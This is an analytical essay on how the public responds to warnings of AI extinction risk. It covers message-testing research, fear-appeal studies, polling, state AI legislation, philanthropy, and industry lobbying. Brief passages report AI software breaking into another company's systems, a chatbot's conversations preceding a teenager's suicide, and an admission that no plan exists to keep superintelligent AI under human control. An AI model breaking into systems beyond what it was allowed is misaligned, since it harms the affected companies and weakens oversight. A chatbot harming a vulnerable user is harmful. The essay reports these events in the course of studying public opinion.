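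Survey researchers call this method best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. It forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary ten-point scale they could give every worrying message an 8. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose people see a message about jobs 100 times and pick it as best 40 times and as worst 15 times. Its score is (40 − 15) / 100, or +0.25. A message about extinction that they saw 100 times and picked as best 20 times and as worst 35 times would score −0.15.

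These scores only compare the messages with each other. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the 18 scores average about zero whether the messages are all stirring or all dull. A negative score doesn't mean that a message puts people off. In the example, respondents still chose the extinction message 20 times as the most compelling of the four.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score in the real test. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. Participants were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk came last. With only three messages per theme, however, one bad message can greatly lower a theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made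 me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged zero. A different set of messages about extinction might also have done better.

Existential risk ranked last or second to last of six themes in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the worst theme in every group. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality, while those over 65 responded especially strongly to messages about children and jobs.

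Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to a concern with security. Age is another possible explanation, since anyone over 65 in 2025 was already an adult when *The Day After* aired in 1983. Of the themes tested, this was the closest to nuclear imagery, but all the messages were in words.

The researchers all work for organizations with an interest in the answer. Two are from the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, and the others are from Blue State, an agency that runs campaigns for clients, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They worry about extinction, but they think the best way to get laws to prevent it is to mobilize people around everyday harms, a strategy the test supports.

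It also measured what people said would move them, rather than what they did. The paper's focus groups suggest that the difference matters. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that did best in the test might therefore lead to few petitions.

Trippenbach and colleagues also examined internet searches, which are closer to behavior. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the statement on extinction risk came out, but even then they were very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero until then, rose at the same time. Two years of warnings about extinction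 evidently had not prevented a present harm from getting attention. But this was one episode, and people who look up regulation don't necessarily want it.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes them defend what they already believe, so they dismiss the message. The second is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The third is that people underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI seems far-fetched to them. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for any of these effects in the case of AI.

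The first explanation doesn't fit their results well. Weapons of mass destruction are a reminder of death, yet they ranked above extinction. The messages about children also ranked above extinction, even though the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves. Evidence from outside this field also counts against the theory. *Many Labs 4*, published by Richard Klein and colleagues in 2022, repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death in 21 laboratories with about 2,000 participants and found no effect.

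There is more research on frightening messages in general, which psychologists call fear appeals. In the meta-analysis *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled results from 248 samples totaling more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another), which is a fairly small effect. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something about the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

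An earlier meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behavior most when people believed that the recommended action would work and that they could carry it out. When people lacked that confidence, the same appeals produced the most defensive reactions, such as denying the danger.

Most of these experiments were about health. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can stop smoking, but a person who hears that AI may kill everyone has no comparable remedy. The October survey asked about the same kinds of action for every theme, and people may believe that a petition could help protect children from chatbots but have no hope that it could prevent the end of the world. If this is why extinction came last, pairing the warning with a specific law should work noticeably better than the warning alone. A researcher could easily test this.

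The fear-appeal studies usually compared a frightening message with a milder one or none at all, whereas the message test compared 18 messages with one another. A warning of extinction could therefore rank last in the October test and still be more persuasive than no message.

There is better evidence for the explanation about personal relevance, although it comes from research on other topics. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives after some event, with suggestions from an AI system that knew their circumstances. Participants who imagined a cyberattack on satellites felt 0.38 standard deviations closer to the issue than people who had read an expert's account of such an attack, and their support for action was 0.54 standard deviations higher. In another experiment, people imagined a long wait to see a medical specialist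 after cuts to science funding. This made the issue feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for funding rose by only 0.16 standard deviations and did not differ significantly from support among people who had written about something unrelated.

Most people have never experienced a satellite cyberattack, but the danger can still feel personal. However, feeling close to a danger did not reliably change what people wanted the government to do. Similarly, viewers of *The Day After* became more worried about nuclear war without changing their minds about arms control.

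Personal relevance also doesn't easily explain why messages about jobs succeed. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 American adults in which 72% were not worried that AI would cost them their jobs or reduce their hours. Respondents were more likely to expect harm to society and the economy than to their own lives. Some may have become more anxious during the following year, but otherwise many of the people who chose warnings about jobs were presumably thinking of other people's jobs.

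### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher. In a post on X, he accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his claims that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that senior figures express more fear in private than in public.

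Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he added that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligent AI under human control. Coxon's post had 110 million views by the next day. Within the week, Amodei published an essay calling on American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Musk and Altman endorsed it.

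None of these estimates was unusual. Axios notes that Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes the reaction to Coxon's tone and timing, and mentions that Washington was already nervous after OpenAI's software broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Coxon had also given up his job, which may have made him more convincing than an executive with a product to sell.

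Specialists and the public probably understood the numbers differently. Inside an AI laboratory, according to Axios, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about something unprecedented. To other people, it sounds like an aircraft manufacturer admitting that one in ten of its planes might crash. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton, himself a specialist, as saying that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who has long been skeptical of these fears, used a nuclear comparison to reassure people, calling doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

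The most widely shared lines from Coxon and Hubinger stated in literal terms that AI could kill people, with no mention of mushroom clouds or Oppenheimer. The public reaction is therefore evidence about apocalyptic warnings, but not much evidence about whether nuclear imagery makes them more effective.

### What Americans told pollsters

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It repeated the question that November, and the same question appeared a year later in the survey in MarketingProfs. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that was completed for the magazine *The Argument* in early June 2026.

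Two more polls followed Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 adults, conducted for *Politico*, that began five days later. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on September 30.

| Date of poll | View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
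| November 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| Late 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| May–June 2026 | Likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% |
| September 13–15, 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Late September 2026 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Only the first three results are directly comparable, and they show concern falling while prominent people kept issuing warnings. The jump from 27% to 63% in 2026 comes mostly from a difference in wording. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could reasonably call it unlikely and also call it a moderate risk. The word "concerned" is vaguer still, because some people may think the question is about how likely extinction is, and others about how bad it would be.

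The *Politico* poll found that 17% of Americans considered it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, and another 20% saw a significant risk. About half believed that AI company leaders who give such warnings were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. 48% wanted to pause development because AI is already good enough, and 31% wanted to continue for its benefits. Polls that offered more options found less support for stopping. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted slower development rather than none.

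In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45%. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 18–21 poll in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

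Only liberals became more worried, and politics is a likelier reason than exposure to apocalyptic news. President Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed fears of extinction, so conservatives who trust him have a reason to discount the warnings, and liberals who don't may take them more seriously. Exposure doesn't easily explain the difference because, until at least late 2024, right-biased outlets mentioned extinction in a larger share of their articles about AI's harms than left-biased outlets did.

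The partisan divide is limited. In the *Politico* poll, 60% of 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. Landymore (2026) notes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the two groups were equally likely to consider destruction almost certain. They disagreed more about what to do: 40% of Trump voters wanted to keep building more powerful systems, compared with 28% of Harris voters. Clearer Thinking, a website that studies reasoning and decisions, found no significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI. However, its measure covered 16 worries, so it could miss a divide over extinction alone.

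### Other countries

The British public also became more worried about AI in 2023. When YouGov first asked Britons in 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% named robots or AI. YouGov (2023) reported that this share rose by ten percentage points after the launch of ChatGPT and the statement on extinction risk. Nobody can separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. Worry rose again after the September 2026 warnings, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Perez and Dutta (2025) found that in Britain, too, people's views of the advantages and disadvantages of particular AI systems varied with their political orientation.

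In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in this and other surveys were concerned about losing control of AI. Similar shares worried about its effect on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%), so a lack of fear of runaway AI probably doesn't explain why extinction came last in the message test.

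Attitudes vary more across the rest of the world. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. American news coverage of AI is also gloomier than coverage in several Asian countries, but journalists may be reflecting public opinion as much as shaping it.

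### Whether the message test still holds

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that warnings of extinction had failed to engage the public, and that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such messages. The events of September 2026 challenge part of this argument. By September 10, Coxon's post had been viewed 142 million times. People who couldn't bear to think about extinction are unlikely to have shared it so widely, though a view on X may be only a glance.

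The ranking is harder to overturn because the polls measured whether people believed in a danger, whereas the message test measured which of several dangers would move them to act. Even if belief in extinction had doubled by the following September, jobs and children could still have ranked ahead of it. Fear of job losses had also grown. Axios reports that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centers long before the warnings.

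Since the test, break-ins by AI systems, such as the one that alarmed Engagious's focus groups, had also given people the concrete examples that Trippenbach and colleagues thought extinction lacked. If their explanation is right, messages about extinction should now score better than they did. A repeat of the test could therefore support their explanation but contradict their advice to campaigners.

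### Parents

Some parents hear a warning of extinction as a warning about their children. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington, saw the September warnings on her phone just after hugging her four-year-old goodbye at school. Kinder runs an organization concerned with AI's effects on jobs and knew the subject well, but told CNN, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

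The message test treated children and existential risk as separate themes, with children near the top and existential risk at the bottom. Kinder's reaction suggests that a single message could belong to both. Coxon's warning gave the end of the decade as its date, when a child who was four in 2026 would be seven or eight. A parent can picture that much more easily than the end of civilization. Kinder is one person with an unusual job, so her case shows only that such a reaction is possible.

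Polls show parents' worries more broadly, but mostly their worries about present harms. In the five-country survey, 52% of parents worried that their children might become friends with an AI, and 69% that they might become romantically attached to one. The Seismic Foundation collected these answers before the news about Adam Raine. Even people without children ranked messages about children second out of the six themes.

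### Fearing AI and using it

Axios describes a "twilight zone" in which most people find AI only modestly useful, for searching or writing better emails, but many who build it or use it obsessively fear it could destroy humanity. A mid-career manager who occasionally uses a chatbot doesn't understand the excitement or the alarm, while a researcher at Anthropic watches the systems improve all day.

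Polls support part of this account. In an earlier YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs reports that people who said they knew a great deal about AI were also more worried about extinction (49%) than respondents overall (36%). Using AI may make people more likely to believe it is powerful. Age could also explain some of the difference, because younger people use AI more and may be more anxious for other reasons.

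In its survey, the Seismic Foundation found a group it named "Tech-Positive Urbanites". They use AI avidly and are more willing than other people to let it manage their money or mentor their children, but they are also unusually worried about it, especially about their jobs. Using a chatbot every day while expecting a catastrophe isn't necessarily inconsistent, because one person who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool without measurably reducing the risk of extinction.

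Many Americans who distrust AI have used it. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it. Because those shares total 121%, at least 21% of Americans were in both groups. Many also expect both harm and benefit from AI. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both.

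Quinnipiac's pollsters asked the same question before and after the September warnings, so their results test whether fear of extinction hides AI's everyday applications. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 34% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, and 55% expected more harm. In late September the figures were 34% and 53%, so people's view of AI in their own lives was almost unchanged after weeks of news about extinction.

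The larger shift came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share who expected more harm rose from 44% to 55% and criticism of AI focused mainly on jobs, deepfakes and electricity bills. Two polls can't show what would have happened without the September warnings, and a general question about good and harm may miss a loss of interest in a specific use, such as medical diagnosis. Still, if apocalyptic talk quickly made people stop thinking about AI's benefits, the effect would likely have appeared in September 2026.

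### Believing a warning and ranking it

A pollster who asks about extinction raises the subject with people who may not have thought about it for months, and who can agree without having to do anything about it. After three years of public warnings about extinction, many more Americans were concerned about present harms. In a YouGov survey before the September warnings, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development.

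Questions that make people choose show more clearly which dangers are most salient to them. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to select up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, more than any other cause. The mushroom cloud evidently still represents a danger that Americans take seriously in its own right. In Quinnipiac's September poll, only weeks after Hubinger had warned about losing control of AI, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. However, harmful use includes both everyday fraud and biological weapons, so the result doesn't show that people worry more about present harms than about catastrophe.

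In the June 2026 poll for *The Argument*, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction was likely ranked AI that high, compared with about 5% of other voters. The figures are rounded, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat it as a priority.

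Some of those voters may have doubted that politicians could do anything about it, which would fit the research on fear appeals. Others may have said "likely" without much thought. Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little idea of how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as the two most exposed to AI.

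The crowding-out argument is probably weaker if most people fear extinction but few act on that fear, because the fear would then take little attention away from other issues. If the September warnings made extinction a priority, it would have competed more with wrongful arrests and deepfakes, at least among voters who can care about only two or three issues at an election. The 63% and 73% in the September polls can't show whether that happened, because neither question covered what people would put second.

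## Effects on lawmakers, funders and AI companies

Most voters who fear extinction don't rank AI among their most important issues, but lawmakers, donors and executives can act on that fear without waiting for voters. Warnings of extinction could therefore crowd out other concerns about AI in institutions, even though doomsday headlines did not consistently distract readers in the Zurich experiments. Anyone can check the records of laws, grants and company decisions, but they don't show how these institutions would have behaved if nobody had warned of extinction in 2023, so any conclusion about crowding out is partly a guess.

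### The extinction statement in the European Parliament

In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read the May 2023 statement's single sentence, including its comparison with nuclear war, to the European Parliament (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Shortly before quoting it, she mentioned disinformation and online threats to privacy, then said AI would improve health care and productivity. After the quotation, she asked members to adopt the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as soon as possible. She also proposed an international scientific panel on AI, modeled on the one for climate change.

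Kayser-Bril's AlgorithmWatch article *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) gives a less favorable account, in which von der Leyen repeated the warning, praised the American AI companies' "voluntary rules" a few seconds later, and within months was pushing to water down the AI Act. The speech doesn't fit this account well. More than 300 words separate the quotation from the voluntary rules, and many of them concern the AI Act and other official measures. The Commission did propose loosening the Act, but in November 2025, more than two years after the speech.

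That proposal gives some support to the critics' view that fear of powerful models pushes biased hiring software down the agenda. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, while the rules for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported in May that EU negotiators had agreed to simplify parts of the Act.

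In the 2023 speech, von der Leyen also promised to start cutting companies' reporting obligations by 25% and announced that she had asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, for a report on Europe's competitiveness. The Commission would have had these reasons to loosen its rules even if nobody had mentioned extinction. It had also proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before the statement. Warnings of extinction may have helped those who wanted to add rules for the most powerful models during the 2023 negotiations, but ChatGPT would probably have put that subject on the agenda anyway.

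### Two laws on catastrophe and 67 on deepfakes

American states provide a larger record because 50 legislatures have been writing AI laws at once. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in *2025 State of State AI Policy* that lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them. Brennen (2026) counted 109 new laws by July 1, 2026, in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*.

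| Subject | Period | Laws enacted | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI subjects | 2025 | 144 | MultiState |
| Deepfakes | 2025 | 67 | MultiState |
| Safety of frontier models | 2025 | 2 | MultiState |
| All AI subjects | January–June 2026 | 109 | Brennen |
| Companion chatbots | January–June 2026 | 14 | Brennen |
| Health insurers' use of AI | January–June 2026 | At least 6 | Brennen |

Two laws from 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers of frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois added a third law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also requires yearly outside audits. Even these laws cover disasters much smaller than the end of the world. California's defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage,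 and a large cyberattack could meet that definition.

Lawmakers did far more about deepfakes. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* lists 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes by January 2026, and 28 with laws on deepfakes in political campaigns. The only federal law in Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026), a list of AI laws from 2023 to 2025 that affect companies, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. States had been passing deepfake laws since 2019 and might have passed more without the talk of extinction, but with 46 states already covered, there was little room for more laws on sexual deepfakes.

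Counts of AI laws differ between organizations. For 2025, New York University's Center on Technology Policy found 159 and MultiState found 144. The Future of Privacy Forum lists only 27 state laws across three years because it leaves out those with no implications for companies. Of the 144 laws MultiState counted, 27 imposed no requirements on anyone, and only 28 imposed specific requirements on private developers or users of AI. The two frontier laws are therefore about 1% of all the AI laws of 2025, but 7% of those 28.

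### Hiring, housing and privacy

Lawmakers have acted more on some of AI's present harms than on others. Hanna and Bender list both deepfake pornography and discrimination as neglected harms, but only the first has led to laws in nearly every state. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) found that dozens of bills that year would have created broad protection against discrimination by algorithms, and that all of them failed. No state passed a new comprehensive privacy law that year either. In 2026 Colorado narrowed its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, the best-known law of its kind.

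Lawmakers proposed many bills on discrimination in 2025, which suggests that they were not too preoccupied with catastrophe to think about it. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) classified 210 bills from that year that could affect companies. Bills on high-risk decisions, such as those about loans or medical care, made up 11.7%, and bills on employment another 9.6%. Bills on frontier models made up 2.9%, and a separate category for AI safety 5.4%. The count leaves out bills on housing, elections and criminal law, so it understates the interest in present harms.

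The bills on discrimination failed later, when they met opposition. According to Gluck and colleagues, business groups and free-market advocates warned that broad rules would stifle innovation. Brennen and colleagues partly blame the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programs, which made laws about bias unattractive in many states. A law against sexual deepfakes costs most businesses nothing, but a law on hiring software creates work for every large employer. This difference explains much of the legislative record without reference to talk of extinction.

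Frontier bills, however, succeeded more often. Judging by the percentages, only six or seven were introduced in 2025, and two became law, whereas no state passed a new standalone law on high-risk decisions. Perhaps a governor who has signed a law on catastrophic risk feels less pressure to sign one on hiring. This may have happened in California, where in 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53 but vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers, objecting that its restrictions were too broad.

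But Newsom had done the reverse in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on catastrophic risk, and signed several bills on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues note his complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous. Even if SB 53 took the place of the employment bill in 2025, the legislature passed a new version, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in 2026, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. The act would forbid employers to fire or discipline anyone on the decision of software alone, which no other state does.

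A comparison of states counts against the critics' idea that a legislature has room for only one AI subject. By MultiState's count, California had taken 38 major actions on AI by the end of 2025, Texas 16, and Illinois and New York 15 each. The three states with frontier laws are all among these four, the most active on AI in general. This doesn't show that concern about catastrophe produced their other AI actions, because large states with full-time legislatures pass more laws of every kind. Colorado, where the retreat on discrimination was most visible, has no frontier law that could have displaced its discrimination rules.

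Apocalyptic warnings probably did influence the frontier AI laws. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement, helped write SB 1047, and the same state senator later sponsored SB 53. Without people who feared a catastrophe, it is hard to see who would have asked for either bill. There were also other causes. Brennen and colleagues think the Trump administration's attempt to stop states from regulating AI provoked some Democratic states into acting, citing the RAISE Act as an example.

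Federal pressure may also have changed which laws states passed in 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge burdensome state AI laws but exempted those on child safety. Brennen suggests the exemption made laws on children's chatbots a safer choice, though he expects the subject would have attracted attention anyway. The number of states that had enacted an AI law by July fell from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026. Any estimate of how apocalyptic talk affected these totals would have to account for the threat of lawsuits.

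### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 analysis of whether AI's present harms lost attention or money after warnings of extinction spread that spring. Its author works on AI governance and is closer to people who worry about extinction than to their critics. The analysis drew on government policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a comparison with environmental campaigns.

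The evidence that talk of hypothetical dangers diverts policymakers from present harms was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, had warned that such talk diverts money and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, fits her warning better. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms.

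The author used a statistical model of the search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. The effect was clearly positive for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, clearly negative for "AI ethics" and "copyright", and unclear for the other ten. The author considered this weak evidence because the model assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search. Searches for "copyright" are also a poor measure, because people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI.

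A rise in searches for Bender is also hard to interpret because reporters often asked her to respond to warnings of extinction during 2023. People may have looked her up because of that argument rather than because of exploited workers. Well-known critics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, possibly for the same reason. The warnings may have made these critics better known without drawing more attention to the other subjects they discuss.

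Grants are a better test, since an organization can spend them on the work it wants to do. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. That is about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its 2021 grant. Ford also raised its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

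These examples rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not much more. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the warnings. The recipients are also among the best-known groups in the field, and a shortage of money would probably have hurt smaller ones first.

In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program on how AI affects democracy, education, jobs and culture. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, the leading funder of work on existential risk from AI, had offered about $40 million for technical safety research. That was only one of its programs, so comparing the two amounts doesn't show which cause receives more money.

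The two causes also get much of their money from different donors, which makes displacement less likely. Open Philanthropy was never the main supporter of the Algorithmic Justice League, so its spending on safety research took little away from that group. A government research agency, or a donor who supports both causes, would have to choose between them. No published yearly totals appear to separate spending on present harms from spending on existential risk. Without them, nobody can tell whether Ford would have given its recipients even more if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

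The comparison with the environment has a similar limit. Rich countries reduced air pollution, a present harm, in the same decades that they began to worry about climate change, but they might have reduced it faster if it had been their only concern.

### Doom as a sales pitch

Critics of AI companies often claim that warnings of extinction are good for business. Kayser-Bril contrasts these warnings with the strategy of the tobacco industry, whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead exaggerate future dangers, which makes present dangers look small and suggests that only the people who built the technology can control it.

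Part of the evidence is that the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, including Musk, did not pause. Weaker evidence is that earlier government documents on AI did not list the collapse of society among its risks, since a White House report of October 2016 did discuss the possibility that intelligent machines would leave humans extinct. It concluded that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy. Officials had therefore heard of the danger before 2023, but some of them later took it more seriously. Kayser-Bril doesn't think the companies planned this change together, and suggests that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

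Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of catastrophe make AI sound extraordinarily powerful to investors and customers, whatever the speaker's motives. If AI can wipe out civilization, Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Serazio accepts that the danger may be real and that people like Coxon mean what they say.

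This would explain why a company might tolerate alarming statements that a carmaker would try to suppress. But the companies' paid advertising is different. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and reports that they emphasize efficiency and helping people build businesses. In others, AI organizes a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. These are the everyday applications that apocalyptic talk supposedly hides, and companies spend a great deal to show them to the public. Serazio would answer that the two messages work together, because the warnings convince people that AI is powerful and the commercials make it familiar.

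Nobody has tested whether the warnings increase sales. Serazio notes that investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI after the 2023 letter, but as Swoboda and colleagues argued about an earlier period, ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. A good test would show investors or business customers the same product with and without a warning from its maker. The nuclear industry's example suggests that warnings could either increase or reduce sales, since the industry has always played down the risk of disasters at its reactors, according to Kayser-Bril.

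### Who opposed the laws

The claim that doom talk produces favorable regulation is easier to check, because companies take public positions on bills. If they wanted laws about catastrophe rather than present harms, they should have welcomed SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but other industry investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded a political group that campaigned against the main sponsor of the RAISE Act.

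Industry lobbyists also use more ordinary arguments. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, objected in December to the growing number of state AI laws, from audits of frontier models to rules on chatbots. It complained about vague definitions, legal uncertainty and the cost of following different rules in different states. It asked for a consistent national approach and did not mention extinction. This is much closer to how other industries have resisted regulation than to the strategy Kayser-Bril describes.

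The laws that passed also don't fit another version of the claim, that large companies want strict rules because small competitors couldn't afford to follow them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a new company would be exempt from most of the requirements.

Critics can reply that the surviving laws are mild, even if the industry may not have wanted them. They mostly require companies to publish safety plans that the companies write themselves, and many already published such plans. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, calls required transparency "the right starting point". The industry probably would not have faced stricter rules on hiring or privacy instead, given how poorly those bills fared in states that never considered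 a frontier law.

Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people tend to ask for more of it. They also mention a 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about its technology. If the allegation is true, OpenAI was trying to limit talk of danger, at least by people it didn't control.

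### Statements and sacrifices

Company leaders also talk about present harms. Amodei, one of the executives most associated with warnings of catastrophe, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it and after weeks of bad publicity. Neither case shows much about what the companies would do without pressure, and a prediction of mass unemployment also advertises how capable the product is.

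Actions that go against a company's commercial interests are better evidence of sincerity. On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making an AI system act as its developers intend). Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it had better filters against misuse. A company that talked about danger only to attract customers would have little reason to withhold its newest models from them.

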